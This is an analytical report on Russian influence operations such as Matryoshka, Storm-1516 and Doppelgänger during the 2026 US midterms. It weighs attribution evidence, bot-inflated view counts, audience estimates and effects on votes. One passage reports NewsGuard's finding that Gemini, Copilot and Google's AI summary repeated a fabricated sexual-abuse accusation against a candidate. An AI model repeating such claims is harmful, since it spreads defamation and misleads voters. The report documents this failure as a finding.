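The best evidence for this explanation concerns Doppelgänger, not Matryoshka. Lyndell used hacked correspondence between Russia's Presidential Administration and the Agency for Social Design, a contractor that coordinated disinformation abroad. The agency kept a folder, intended for the Administration, of publications about the Doppelgänger group's work. The folder included American politicians' reposts of a false story that Ukrainian officials had bought yachts with Western aid.

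The agency also put debunks of the yacht story in the folder and counted these corrections as results, though fact-checkers had published them to limit the damage. If Matryoshka's managers keep similar folders, attracting journalists is also a way to impress their paymasters, because any press coverage goes into the report.

Rid (2024), in *The Lies Russia Tells Itself*, drew on an earlier leak from the same agency and argued that its staff exaggerated their success to their bosses. This makes it plausible that a Russian contractor would inflate its numbers. But Lyndell describes reposts, debunks and other press reports in the folder, not purchased views, and no leaked document yet shows how Matryoshka reports its work or to whom.

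The network's funders may also know that the views are false. An official who has to justify a budget to his superiors might prefer a large view count to an accurate one. In that case, his superiors may be deceived, or they may know too.

### Which purpose fits the 2026 posts

The missing likes fit the paymaster explanation best. Voters and editors who open a post on X see its views and likes together and can notice the mismatch, but a manager reading a list of view totals can't. If the operators had mainly wanted to convince people on X, they could have added a few hundred false likes per post to make the clips look much more natural. But false likes on X are relatively expensive and X removes many of them, so the operators may have left them out for practical reasons.

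The speed of the views suggests they are meant more for people on X than for readers of a monthly report. Such a report would show the same total whether the views arrived in an hour or over three weeks, and slower delivery would be less conspicuous. Reaching 200,000 views on the first day matters only to people who see the post that day. It is also possible that the operators simply never set their software to run more slowly.

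Of the possible reasons for buying views, getting X to recommend the clips fits the evidence worst. Persuading ordinary users is possible, but the false views could reach few of them. Attracting journalists has the strongest support in Matryoshka's own record, although that record shows what the operation wants, not why it buys views. Impressing the operation's paymasters is quite plausible but remains conjecture until someone finds Matryoshka's internal reports.

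Comparing the operation's own posts could narrow down why the operators inflate views, even without a leak. If they inflate only the clips they send to newsrooms, they probably want journalists to see the numbers. If clips that tag nobody get the same 200,000 views, a quota or habit becomes a more likely explanation. Researchers who saved the September posts, with their tags and early view counts, may already have enough data to check.

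## Attributing the videos and the views

The statement that Russian bots inflated the views of Matryoshka's videos combines four claims: that the posts belong to one campaign, that the campaign is Matryoshka's, that the Russian state is behind it, and that the people who made the videos also supplied the views. Some of these could be true without the others. For example, a contractor in Moscow could make the videos without orders from the Kremlin and pay a seller in another country for the views.

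| Question | Best evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Do the posts belong to one campaign? | Shared slogan, format, appeal and dates | Strong for clips with the slogan, moderate for lookalikes |
| Is the campaign Matryoshka? | Two research groups matched it to the operation's earlier habits | Strong, though outsiders can check only part of it |
| Does the Russian state direct it? | Signs of Russian origin, and aims that suit the Kremlin | Strong for Russian origin, moderate for a state link, weak for direct orders |
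| Did the same people supply the views? | Views arrived within an hour of posting | Moderate that the operators arranged them, weak on whose accounts delivered them |

### Whether the posts belong together

The eight posts of 11 and 12 September are easy to group because their clips share CNN branding, a slogan and a closing appeal. People working separately probably would not have produced clips with all three in common within two days. The three Cameo clips of 18 September had a New York Times logo instead, but used the same slogan and a similar appeal.

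From 12 September, anyone who had seen The Insider's report could have added #AllDemocratsAreCriminals to their own video, so the hashtag became weaker evidence of a clip's source. Linking later clips to the first ones therefore requires another shared feature, such as real footage of an actor with a false voice. The musicians' clips of 22 September clearly belong together, since all three end with the same statement about the number of seats up for election, but only resemblance connects them to the celebrity campaign.

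The accounts also suggest that whoever ran them was hiding their identity. Among the posts that Graphika links to, one account's handle refers to the Indian army and another's to driving for Uber, but both posted fake news reports about the Democratic Party. This fits Graphika's view that some of the accounts were repurposed. Ordinary Republicans sharing a slogan they liked would have no need to use somebody else's old account.

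### Matching the campaign to Matryoshka

Graphika has "high confidence" in its attribution, which it bases on the features of the posts and videos and on how they spread. It doesn't mention payment records, login data or other evidence from inside the operation. It names two producers, Matryoshka and the Foundation to Battle Injustice, an organisation founded by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late head of the Wagner mercenary group. Graphika assesses the German and American material together and doesn't say who made which item. The foundation published an article attacking Friedrich Merz on 7 September, so its role may have been limited to Germany.

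An indicator is useful for attribution if it appears much more often in Matryoshka's posts than in other people's fakes. As an example with invented percentages, suppose that 90% of Matryoshka's clips carry a stolen news logo, and so do 30% of other political fakes. Finding a logo then triples the odds that a clip is Matryoshka's, so an analyst who started with a 10% chance would raise it to 25%. Suppose also that 20% of Matryoshka's clips come from an account that has already posted one of its known fakes, compared with 0.1% of other fakes. Finding such an account would multiply the odds by 200 and raise the chance from 10% to about 96%. One reused account can therefore be stronger evidence than many similar-looking screenshots.

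Reused accounts are also the hardest evidence for outsiders to inspect, because The Insider withheld the links it used to check the September accounts. Such evidence may also become rarer, since some Matryoshka accounts now post only once.

The distribution pattern, with seed accounts, tagged newsrooms and bursts of reposts, is moderately strong evidence that the videos came from Matryoshka. A political prankster might well copy CNN's graphics but has little reason to send the result to fact-checkers. In 2024, DFRLab linked election-fraud posts to Matryoshka partly because they combined a video imitating a news outlet with a QR code, a similarly unusual habit that CheckFirst and the technology group Reset Tech had already seen in the network's posts. Recorded Future says the codes were meant to make the content look verified.

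Borrowed logos are weaker evidence of who made a video because other forgers use them too. The fake Cleveland newscast about Sherrod Brown carried a local station's branding, but researchers think another operation, Storm-1516, made it. Logos can still help to show that a clip is fake.

Recurring themes are moderate evidence of who made a video. Many Americans oppose aid to Ukraine or believe that Democrats are corrupt, so those two themes don't help much with attribution. Accusations of child abuse are stronger evidence, because they appeared in fakes about Gabriel Attal and then, about two weeks later, in fakes about American Democrats. Some of the September videos also falsely cited VIGINUM, the French agency that investigated Matryoshka in 2024. The people running Matryoshka have good reason to know about VIGINUM, which few American voters have heard of.

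An analyst shouldn't count all these matches as separate confirmations, because the logo, captions and synthetic narrator might come from one template, and anyone who copied it would reproduce all three. Graphika and Antibot4Navalny also seem to rely on similar evidence, so a very good imitation could fool both. Their agreement mainly protects against carelessness or bias in either group.

### How firmly to word it

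The Stochastic Parrot reports that AFP's fact-checkers wrote that the videos "appear to be the work of" Matryoshka, while Bloomberg and the outlets that carried its story attributed them to Matryoshka without qualification. AFP had helped to expose the operation in January 2024, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain its caution. Both wordings could be reasonable. A fact-check usually deals with particular clips, and the evidence for one clip may be little more than a resemblance, whereas Bloomberg was describing a campaign, for which there is more evidence.

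But attributions stated without hedging tend to include more than the name of the operation. The Stochastic Parrot's summary of Bloomberg's story describes a Russian "state-backed" operation, which is a claim about the Kremlin as well as about Matryoshka. AFP's phrase includes no claim about the Kremlin. Graphika calls the operation "Russia-aligned", a term that means it serves Russian interests but does not specify who pays for it. Graphika's "high confidence" applies only to who produced the material, but a reader could easily take it as applying to state control.

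### Whether the Russian state directs it

In a 2024 report, Recorded Future wrote that the activity "almost certainly" originates from Russia, citing evidence from CheckFirst, and that the operation's administrators "likely" have an ongoing relationship with the Russian government or affiliated organisations. US intelligence agencies use "almost certainly" for a probability of 95% to 99% and "likely" for 55% to 80%. If Recorded Future used the terms the same way, it allowed for a 20% to 45% chance that no such relationship existed.

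A relationship with a ministry also does not necessarily mean that the ministry directs the work. It could approve each video, pay a contractor and leave the details to the contractor's staff, or tolerate patriotic businessmen who hope to win a contract later. Recorded Future's wording would cover much of this range.

Its argument for a state link is that the operation's messages suit the Kremlin and its output seemed to need substantial resources. In 2024, Recorded Future thought the work required people skilled in public relations, marketing, programming and content creation, as well as staff to follow the news and run the emails and accounts. The argument from resources has probably become weaker, because by 2026 a few people with a voice-cloning program and a language model could do much of this work. Running a campaign in several languages for three years still suggests steady funding,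 but wealthy private backers could provide that too.

VIGINUM's findings are also stronger evidence that the campaign is Russian in origin than that the state directed it. The agency's 2024 report called Matryoshka a "pro-Russian campaign" and traced most of the fakes to Russian-language Telegram channels, where they had appeared before they reached X. The operators evidently followed those channels or supplied them, but the Telegram posts don't show who was paying the operators.

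The public evidence about who runs Doppelgänger, the Russian operation that clones news websites, is stronger than the evidence for Matryoshka. *One Network, Three Ballots* (2026), a report by the American threat-intelligence company Alethea, notes that the US Justice Department has publicly attributed Doppelgänger to two companies, the Social Design Agency and Structura, acting at the direction of Russia's Presidential Administration. The United States and the European Union have also imposed sanctions. No equivalent indictment or sanctions listing seems to exist for Matryoshka.

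Alethea could also use technical traces to connect the October 2026 posts to Doppelgänger. Two of the cloned news sites had domain names registered seven seconds apart in May 2025, and the third followed 90 minutes later. Links in the posts passed through a chain of redirects that researchers had repeatedly seen Doppelgänger use. Matryoshka's clips play directly on X, so they leave fewer traces of this kind.

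The case for state direction would be much stronger if the contractors behind Doppelgänger also ran Matryoshka. Recorded Future tracks the two operations separately but doesn't rule out an organisational connection. Both impersonate Western media, and AFP found bots associated with Doppelgänger promoting Matryoshka's content. But the shared bots might only mean that both operations hired the same supplier.

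### What the lawmakers said about the classified report

On 21 October 2026, Senator Mark Warner and Representative Jim Himes told reporters about classified material they had received on foreign efforts to influence the midterms. *Lawmakers say US briefing showed Russia targeting Democrats with misinformation* (Landay, 2026) describes an election security briefing that the two lawmakers had requested from the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. *Democrat lawmakers say Russia is aiming to undermine party ahead of midterms* (Matishak, 2026) describes a US intelligence community assessment that had gone to Congress in the preceding days. The two articles probably describe the same findings.

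The lawmakers made these points about what the intelligence covered:

- Russia was waging the same kind of online campaign against Democrats that US agencies had tracked in 2016, 2020 and 2024. Himes summed up Moscow's conduct as "the same old, same old".
- Russia was also trying to create "chaos" and make voters distrust institutions and voting machines.
- China, Iran and North Korea were trying to influence Americans too, with China's efforts more narrowly targeted.
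- No country was trying to hack election infrastructure or change votes.

Meduza, citing Politico, adds that the report describes Moscow using AI tools to spread disinformation. *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026) includes supporters of Ukraine among the targets. But Matishak writes that both lawmakers hedged on how explicit the Kremlin's actions had been, and Himes said the details of the misinformation were classified.

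In the accounts by Landay, Matishak and Meduza, neither lawmaker names Matryoshka or describes the celebrity clips or the false views. The operation's name may appear in the classified text, but the public can't check. The lawmakers' remarks support the claim that Russia was trying to harm Democrats online. They make a state link to Matryoshka somewhat more plausible but don't confirm it.

Warner mentioned fake AI-made advertisements about James Talarico and Jon Ossoff, both of whom Matryoshka had targeted in September, but Landay attributes that part of his remarks to news reports, not to the briefing. Warner was also speaking the day after Storm-1516's videos about Talarico appeared, so he may well have had those in mind. It would be a mistake to quote him as saying that US intelligence had confirmed who made a particular video.

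Both men are Democrats, and their party stood to gain from the message two weeks before an election. But Republicans on the intelligence committees could presumably see the same material and contradict them. The White House and Clayton's office did not immediately respond to Landay's request for comment.

The closest thing to an official statement about the September videos is the assessment that unnamed US officials gave the New York Times that month. It relates more directly to the celebrity clips than anything Warner or Himes said, but readers can't judge what the officials based it on.

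### Denials from Moscow

The Russian embassy in Washington didn't immediately answer Landay's questions about the lawmakers' claims. It also didn't immediately respond to the Associated Press about the Talarico and Brown videos, according to MPR News. Russia has denied interfering in American elections, according to both reports.

The Stochastic Parrot found a Kremlin denial in a 17 July story by TASS, the Russian state news agency, but the story appeared almost two months before the first known celebrity clips. None of the 18 items it compared contained a Russian response to the Matryoshka findings. Presenting the July denial alongside the October allegations without its date would wrongly suggest that Moscow had answered them.

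A specific denial would also be weak evidence, since the Kremlin would presumably deny directing Matryoshka whether or not it did. But the denial could include a claim that investigators could check, such as that a named company had closed before the videos appeared.

### Could anyone have made the clips?

No named researcher appears to have published a detailed case against the Matryoshka attribution, but reasons for doubt are easy to find. Making the clips takes no special equipment, and anyone can copy a news logo. VIGINUM and CheckFirst had been publicly describing the operation's routine since 2024, so an imitator could have followed their descriptions. Alethea adds that commercial vendors sell bulk accounts and other parts of Doppelgänger's methods, so a non-Russian buyer could imitate much of a Russian operation.

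Americans were also making AI videos of the same candidates. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) describes an advertisement by the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the party's Senate campaign arm, in which an AI-altered Talarico speaks to the camera in a video he never filmed. A detector could correctly flag that advertisement as synthetic, but it would be wrong to conclude from this that the advertisement was Russian.

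The sceptics are right that cloned voices don't identify a maker, but the attribution doesn't depend on the voices. An imitator would also have had to collect old or hijacked accounts and follow the operation's posting routine. If The Insider's check was sound, the imitator would have needed control of accounts that already belonged to the network. The campaign also fits a longer series. Similar fakes attacked politicians in France and Germany before or during the American campaign, and Spain's elections became a target in November. An American prankster would have no obvious reason to target all three countries. This argument is partly circular, however, because the same researchers grouped the foreign fakes with the American ones.

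A Russian operation is a much simpler explanation for the videos than a plot to frame Russia, though such a plot is possible in principle. Some of the September fakes promoted the idea of a plot by accusing Democrats of "false-flag operations". Anyone framing Russia would have had to publicize their own plot through the same kinds of accounts, whereas Russian operators who expected to be exposed could have spread the accusation to confuse people about who was responsible.

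### Who supplied the views

The people who make a video may not be the ones who make it look popular. In November 2024, accounts with no previous posts published election-fraud videos that resembled Matryoshka's, but the cryptocurrency bots that reposted some of them belonged to a separate network. DFRLab found that this network also had a political history, much of it Chinese.

The network had spread a deepfake that showed the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs, and an image of a scholar defending China's claims in the South China Sea. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute had attributed both to a covert Chinese campaign. The bots had also pushed stories about Young Kim, a Republican congresswoman from California who was running for re-election, and reposted Chinese-language advertisements for services that sell fake engagement.

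DFRLab thought the overlap might mean "tacit cooperation" between Russian and Chinese actors, but found no evidence that the two governments had coordinated the campaign. The advertisements suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the network may have worked for anybody who paid. A Russian customer and a Chinese one could then have used the same bots without knowing about each other. "Chinese bot network" is a fair description of where the network seems to come from, but it isn't evidence that Beijing wanted to help the Russians.

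This case shows that the people who make a video and those who amplify it can be different, but it doesn't show that they were in 2026. DFRLab could examine the network because X shows which accounts have reposted a post, whereas nobody outside X can see which accounts viewed the September and October clips. Alethea identified more than 1,000 accounts that quoted posts from Doppelgänger's October campaign, and every one it sampled had joined X within the same 8.5 hours on 5 October. Alethea could not have sampled those accounts if they had only viewed the posts.

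Even so, the locations X reports can be misleading. X labeled most of Doppelgänger's amplifiers as based in Turkey. Alethea found no evidence of Turkish involvement and warned that the labels reflect connection points, which users can mask. Some of the posts also attacked Turkey, which makes a Turkish sponsor very unlikely. Similarly, if X reported that most of Matryoshka's views came from Vietnam or Brazil, that might show only where a seller kept its devices.

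The timing of the views supports a more limited conclusion, that Matryoshka probably arranged them. If a post reaches 200,000 views in its first hour, the supplier of those views must have learned of it almost immediately. An unrelated bot network could find one new clip that quickly by chance, but it's hard to see how it would keep doing so for clips from obscure accounts. Most likely, the operators sent the posts' addresses to a seller or used their own software to add the views. It is therefore too strong to say that "Russian bots" delivered the views, unless "Russian" refers only to the customer.

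### The Talarico videos and Storm-1516

On 20 October, the day after early voting opened in Texas, an account on X posted two videos in which a man claimed that Talarico had sexually assaulted him in 2012, when he was a pupil in San Antonio. Talarico did teach at the school at that time, and the account used the name of a real former pupil. Lead Stories reached that former pupil by phone the next day (*FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee*, 2026). He said that he was not the man in the video and that Talarico had never abused him. He suspected that somebody had made it with pictures from his Facebook page.

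The interview is strong evidence that the videos are fabricated, but it doesn't show who made them. According to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026), Graphika assessed with high confidence on 21 October that Storm-1516 was responsible. In October 2024, the same operation released a video in which a man posing as a former student of Tim Walz made a very similar accusation. Darren Linvill, a media forensics expert at Clemson University, told the Associated Press that accounts sharing the new videos had previously shared Storm-1516's material, and he called the videos "likely" products of that network.

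Linvill's finding is a good example of reused accounts as evidence, but it concerns the people who shared the videos. Some accounts might share every attack on Democrats they see, whoever made it. The match with the Walz video adds evidence about the content itself. Neither finding is conclusive alone, but together they make a fairly strong case.

The operation is easy to confuse with Matryoshka. Both attacked Talarico and Brown within six weeks, and both used AI and posted on X.

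| | Matryoshka | Storm-1516 | Doppelgänger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active against the midterms | From early September | From 20 October at the latest | From 7 October |
| Typical material | Short clips with celebrities and news logos | A supposed victim speaking to camera, a fake local newscast | Short personal posts, some linking to cloned news sites |
| Reported reach | Up to 200,000 views on a post, apparently inflated | Over 1.3 million views on one post | About 150,000 quote posts, little real engagement |
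| Public link to the Russian state | "Likely" relationship, according to Recorded Future | Link to military intelligence, according to Meduza | Contractors under the Presidential Administration, according to the US Justice Department |

Someone who confused the two operations and credited Matryoshka with the Talarico videos would raise its highest reported view count more than sixfold. They might also assume that Matryoshka shares Storm-1516's link to military intelligence, though no published evidence seems to support such a link for Matryoshka. It would also be wrong to dismiss the videos' 1.3 million views as fake because of Bloomberg's 16 October story, which came out four days before the videos existed.

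Checking a clip's date and the accounts that posted it is the best protection against these mistakes. A Talarico clip from mid-September, posted alongside CNN-branded celebrity videos, is probably Matryoshka's. One from 20 October that shows a former pupil is almost certainly a copy of a Storm-1516 video. If a Talarico clip fits neither description, "a suspected Russian operation" might be as precise as the evidence allows, and even that label requires more evidence than an AI-generated face.

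### Did strikes on Yandex silence the bots?

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest search company. Within a day of the third strike, people on X claimed that Russian-run accounts had gone quiet among supporters of Donald Trump, the German party AfD and the British party Reform UK. DiResta notes that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, promoted the theory. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* examined six of the most popular posts, which had 6.3 million views in total.

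The claim is about who runs the Matryoshka accounts as well as when they post. If known accounts had all stopped posting when a Russian data centre caught fire, and started again when it reopened, that would have been fairly good evidence that somebody ran them from there, which helps explain why people found the story appealing.

Its main evidence was a chart from Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, in which automated traffic from Yandex's network fell to 0.4% of its recent peak. The chart was real, but it didn't measure social media accounts. Most of that traffic comes from Yandex's crawler, the software that visits web pages so the search engine can list them, and the crawler stops when Yandex goes offline. One version, with 674,000 views, had Reform UK's logo next to the chart and a claim that the party's traffic had collapsed, although the chart contained no data about the party.

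Graphika then counted posts in communities related to the AfD. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 accounts published 40,365 posts, 4% fewer than the 42,040 posts published by 1,037 accounts a week earlier. The Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38% over the previous 11 weeks, so this change is unremarkable. The average number of posts per account also changed little, from 40.5 to 39.5.

Tomáš Zdechovský, a Czech member of the European Parliament, posted a chart in which activity around the AfD fell by 30% and then by 56%, adding that this would be telling "if confirmed". The French newspaper Le Parisien repeated the claim the next day under a headline about a collapse in pro-Trump and pro-AfD activity. Graphika points out that the chart lists no platform or source. The clearest declines in Graphika's own data were in Russian-speaking communities, where people might well have had trouble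 getting online.

These figures refute the claim that a large part of the AfD's online support disappeared. They don't rule out that some Russian bots went offline, because a community of about a thousand accounts could lose a few dozen without an unusual change. They also don't measure Matryoshka, which isn't an AfD community and needs only a small number of accounts to publish its videos.

Testing whether the strikes affected Matryoshka would require a list of its accounts or clips, compiled the same way before and after the strikes. If the network published an average of five videos a day at random times, the low end of Antibot4Navalny's estimate, a day with none would happen by chance about once in 150 days, so even a short silence would stand out. But its accounts post in bursts, which makes quiet days more common, so a researcher would have to compare any gap in October with gaps in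 earlier months. A pause still wouldn't prove that the bots ran on Yandex's servers, since the operators could have lost their own internet access or taken a few days off.

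## Estimating how many people saw the videos and whether it mattered

Bots may have supplied nearly all of the 200,000 views on a Matryoshka post, but some real people probably saw it too. Outsiders can estimate how many from the post's likes, replies and reposts, because ordinary viewers react at a roughly known rate. For a typical post, this method gives a few thousand views by real people, though the true figure could be several times higher or lower.

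### Working back from engagement

Dividing a post's engagement by a normal engagement rate gives an estimate of its real views. The post in the earlier example displays 200,000 views and has 40 interactions. If 1% of real views lead to an interaction, the estimate is 4,000 real views (40 ÷ 0.01). It rises to 8,000 if the rate is 0.5% and falls to 2,000 if the rate is 2%.

Some of the 40 may come from the operation's own accounts, and an analyst has to subtract those first:

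real views ≈ (E − b) ÷ r

E is the engagement on the post, b is the part that came from inauthentic accounts, and r is the rate at which real viewers react. The table shows how much b and r affect the result.

| Assumed engagement rate | Real views if all 40 interactions are genuine | Real views if only 10 are genuine |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in the NATO centre's advertising test | 40,000 | 10,000 |
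| 0.5% | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 1% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 2% | 2,000 | 500 |
| 2.5%, the average for 2024 election posts | 1,600 | 400 |

Chance has a smaller effect. A post that would get 40 interactions on average might get anywhere from about 28 to 53. At a rate of one interaction per 100 views, that means 2,800 to 5,300 views.

The engagement rate should come from posts whose real audience is about the same size as the fake video's. Engagement rates tend to fall as views rise, so a rate from posts with 200,000 genuine views would likely be too low and make the estimated audience too large. The election posts that Li and Gao studied are a closer match, averaging about 2,100 views. An analyst could start with a guess of 4,000 views, collect ordinary political videos with about that many, and recalculate using their engagement rate.

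The people who see the post also have to be similar. Matryoshka tags newsrooms and fact-checkers, who may well open a clip without liking or sharing it. If they make up much of the audience, the true engagement rate is low and the estimate will miss many viewers. The estimate could be too high for a clip that circulates among committed partisans, who may like almost anything that attacks the other side.

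Bot engagement always makes the estimate too high. DiResta points out that some accounts in a network often create content while others amplify it, so the number of likes can mislead. An analyst can partly correct for this by checking the public list of reposters. If 12 of 15 reposts came from accounts that otherwise promote cryptocurrency, the analyst could assume that 80% of the likes are also false. That would leave eight genuine interactions out of 40, or 800 views if 1% of views lead to an interaction. The assumption could be wrong, because an operator may buy likes and reposts from different sellers.

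Forty interactions would be a lot for an account of this kind. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* summarises data from the company Two Six Technologies, in which a typical inauthentic account on X got one engagement for every 3 to 50 posts. Even the most successful pro-Russian accounts, which had tens of thousands of followers, averaged only 17 to 22 engagements per post. An obscure Matryoshka account with 40 interactions on one post has therefore either done unusually well or been artificially boosted. The comparison is imperfect because Two Six left out accounts that operators use once and abandon, and Matryoshka has many of those.

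Late views offer a second estimate of the real audience that doesn't depend on likes. The growth curve for ordinary posts puts about 56% of first-day views after the first hour. Suppose a post shows 200,000 views after an hour and 201,000 after a day. If the bots had stopped by the end of the first hour, the last 1,000 views came from people, and the real total for the day would be about 1,800 (1,000 ÷ 0.56). Bloomberg's finding that the counts stopped completely would imply almost no real audience. But if X rounds displayed counts to the nearest thousand, several hundred late views could go unnoticed.

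Both methods estimate views, not people. If each person saw the post 1.3 times on average, 4,000 views would mean about 3,100 people.

### Published estimates for Matryoshka's posts

Mother Jones estimated that one of the posts with inflated views had probably reached only a few thousand X users, according to The Stochastic Parrot. That fits the range of 2,000 to 8,000, but it may not be independent support. Anyone outside X would probably also have to estimate reach from engagement, and their estimate would then have the same weaknesses. The estimate also covers a single post, so multiplying it by the number of posts in the campaign would be a guess.

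In a September report on the first CNN-branded celebrity clips, MS NOW said that the campaign hadn't gone viral and that its most popular posts had drawn only dozens of interactions. *Dems Try to Reboot Russiagate* (Greenfield, 2026), a column in the conservative FrontPage Magazine, quotes the passage. The column was circulating by the early morning of 12 September, so MS NOW may have published before The Insider did.

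If "dozens" means between 24 and 96, a rate of 1% gives 2,400 to 9,600 real views for the most popular posts. Even if all eight posts from 11 and 12 September had reached the top of that range, they would have had fewer than 80,000 real views in total, and the same people may have seen several. But MS NOW took its reading within a day or so of some of the posts appearing, so later reactions could have raised the totals a little.

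### How the Talarico videos spread

Storm-1516's videos accusing James Talarico of sexual assault are much more likely to have reached a large audience, because prominent accounts shared one of them. According to NPR, an account that was about a month old and had few followers published the two videos on 20 October, and 15 accounts that Darren Linvill identified as bots immediately shared the post. About 12 hours later, three X accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Other accounts then pasted those posts into replies to politicians and journalists.

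One of the videos had roughly 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to Alethea's analysis. Shalev (2026), in *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, reports more than 500,000 views by Wednesday 21 October and says that one of the accounts that shared the video had 185,000 followers. NBC gives the highest figure, more than 1.3 million views for a single post. These figures are compatible because they come from different times and a video's total isn't the same as a post's.

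The large accounts are the best evidence that many of these views were real. An account with 185,000 followers can put a video in front of tens of thousands of people without any bots, and X may recommend the post to many more. But researchers told NPR that all three accounts had amplified Storm-1516's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships on X. The fact that they shared the video therefore isn't good evidence that it was spreading on its own. Somebody may have paid for the posts, even if the followers who saw them were ordinary users.

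No one seems to have published a test of whether bots also inflated the Talarico view counts, though anyone who saved the post could easily run one. At an engagement rate of 0.5% to 1%, 1.3 million views should bring 6,500 to 13,000 interactions. A total near that range would support the view count, provided the interactions came from real accounts, while a few hundred would suggest that most of the views were fake.

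By late on 21 October, X had suspended the original account and one of the three large ones, and the other two had deleted their posts. But on 27 October the Associated Press still found copies of the Talarico and Sherrod Brown videos online, some with hundreds of shares, MPR News reports. People share deliberately, so hundreds of shares are better evidence of interest than hundreds of views, though some of the shares may have come from bots.

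The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* says that more than 850,000 "people" watched the Talarico video on its first day. That figure is almost certainly too high, given repeat views and at least 15 bots.

The same article describes an audience that X's counts leave out, people who ask chatbots about the claim. Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard asked chatbots whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim, and so did the AI summary in Google's search results, which cited pages that didn't mention the matter. The chatbots had little reliable text to draw on at that point. Lead Stories searched Google News and Yahoo News on 21 October and found no report of the accusation from an established outlet (*Fact Check*,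 2026). NewsGuard showed that a voter could have received the false answer, but nobody outside the companies knows how many voters asked.

### Matryoshka's largest known audience

Matryoshka once reached millions of people. In February 2025 it made a fake E! News video claiming that USAID, the US foreign aid agency, had paid celebrities to visit Ukraine. Elon Musk and Donald Trump Jr. shared it. The Insider's *Fake video about USAID shutdown shared by Elon Musk* reports more than 13 million views for the video and another 12 million for a thread that summarised it, and calls this the network's biggest success to date.

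NewsGuard's count is higher, at 31 million views for the hoax (Maitland and Sadeghi, *Russia's Latest Target*). Either total may include repeat views, but the scale is believable because Musk had more than 200 million followers at the time, and 13 million views is about 6% of that.

No politician or celebrity with millions of followers seems to have shared the celebrity clips of September 2026. Journalists would very probably have noticed, as they did with the USAID video. That video got 13 million views rather than a few thousand because two men shared it, so an average for Matryoshka's posts can be very misleading.

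### From seeing a clip to changing a vote

Not everyone who sees a video will believe it, and far fewer people will change their vote because of it. As a rough illustration, suppose the Talarico post's 1.3 million views came from 800,000 real people, spread across the country in proportion to population. About 9% of them, or 72,000, would live in Texas. If one in a hundred of those Texans decided not to vote for Talarico because of the video, he would lose 720 votes, or about 0.01% of the roughly 8 million cast in the state's 2022 race for governor. Texans were probably more interested in the video than other Americans, but even if they made up half the audience, he would lose 4,000 votes, enough to decide only an extremely close race.

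The one-in-a-hundred figure is invented and may be too high. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency Foreign Influence Campaign on Twitter in the 2016 US Election* (Eady, Paskhalis, Zilinsky and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence on this point. The Internet Research Agency was a company in St Petersburg that employed people to pose as Americans online. The researchers had a panel of about 1,500 US Twitter users who answered surveys during the 2016 campaign and agreed to have their answers linked to their accounts. This let the researchers compare how much Russian material had appeared in each person's feed with changes in that person's opinions and voting plans.

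One per cent of the users accounted for 70% of the exposure, and most of the exposure was among people who strongly identified as Republicans. In the last month of the campaign, the average respondent could have seen about four posts a day from the Russian accounts, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

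Their study has limits that matter here. It measured which posts reached people's feeds, not whether people read them. It covered Twitter but not Facebook, and it didn't test the effect of the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and leaked. A sample of 1,500 could miss a small effect, or a large one on a few people. The agency's accounts mostly joined in everyday political arguments for months, which is quite different from accusing a candidate of a crime two weeks before an election.

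Bail, Guay, Maloney and colleagues (2020) reached a similar result for a later period in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's Impact on the Political Attitudes and Behaviors of American Twitter Users*. They followed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in late 2017 and found no substantial change on six measures among those who had interacted with the agency's accounts. These people already tended to have highly partisan networks, so there was little room to polarise them further. The study didn't cover an election and couldn't rule out small effects.

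The followers of a right-wing account that shares an attack on Talarico are presumably also unlikely to vote for him. Linvill told NPR that it is "hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever" but that an operation can reinforce what people already believe. Lisa Kaplan, the founder of Alethea, thinks Russian posts late in a campaign are meant to provoke anger or fear to affect turnout. If she is right, a study of whether people switched parties would miss part of the effect, such as Republicans who would have stayed home but voted because of the video.

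Linvill, his colleague Patrick Warren and others at Clemson have tried measuring attention instead. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) describes the Clemson team's new paper, which followed Storm-1516's invented stories about Volodymyr Zelensky through social media and into Google searches. Searches are useful evidence because people make them for their own reasons and Google records them separately from X. A rise in searches shows that a story got people's attention, but not that they believed it, since someone who searches for a rumour may be checking whether it is false.

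No published study seems to have measured the effect of the 2026 videos on votes. Open Measures' *After the Vote*, a review of online activity published on 24 November, concludes that the election results heightened tensions within political communities but didn't set off disruptive activity. This is mildly reassuring, given that Jim Himes said Russia wanted "chaos". But the review can't show whether the videos contributed to the tensions, which a national election would have produced anyway.

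The election results also can't show whether the videos mattered. A candidate the videos attacked could have lost narrowly for many other reasons, or won by less than they would have without the videos. A useful study would have had to survey the same voters before and after the videos appeared and find out who had seen one. With real audiences of a few thousand per post, even a survey of 10,000 Americans would probably include almost nobody who had seen a particular Matryoshka clip.

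### Whether the campaign was worth worrying about

Greenfield mocks the idea that posts with dozens of interactions could tilt the midterms, and says a teenager with a powerful gaming PC could have made the clips. He is right about the scale, at least for the posts he was discussing. He is also right to object to MS NOW's statement that the actors were telling people to vote Republican, since the clips only told viewers not to vote for Democrats. But a small audience is no evidence of who made the videos. His column also came out more than five weeks before the Talarico videos, so it can't support the broader claim that Russian operations went unnoticed in this election.

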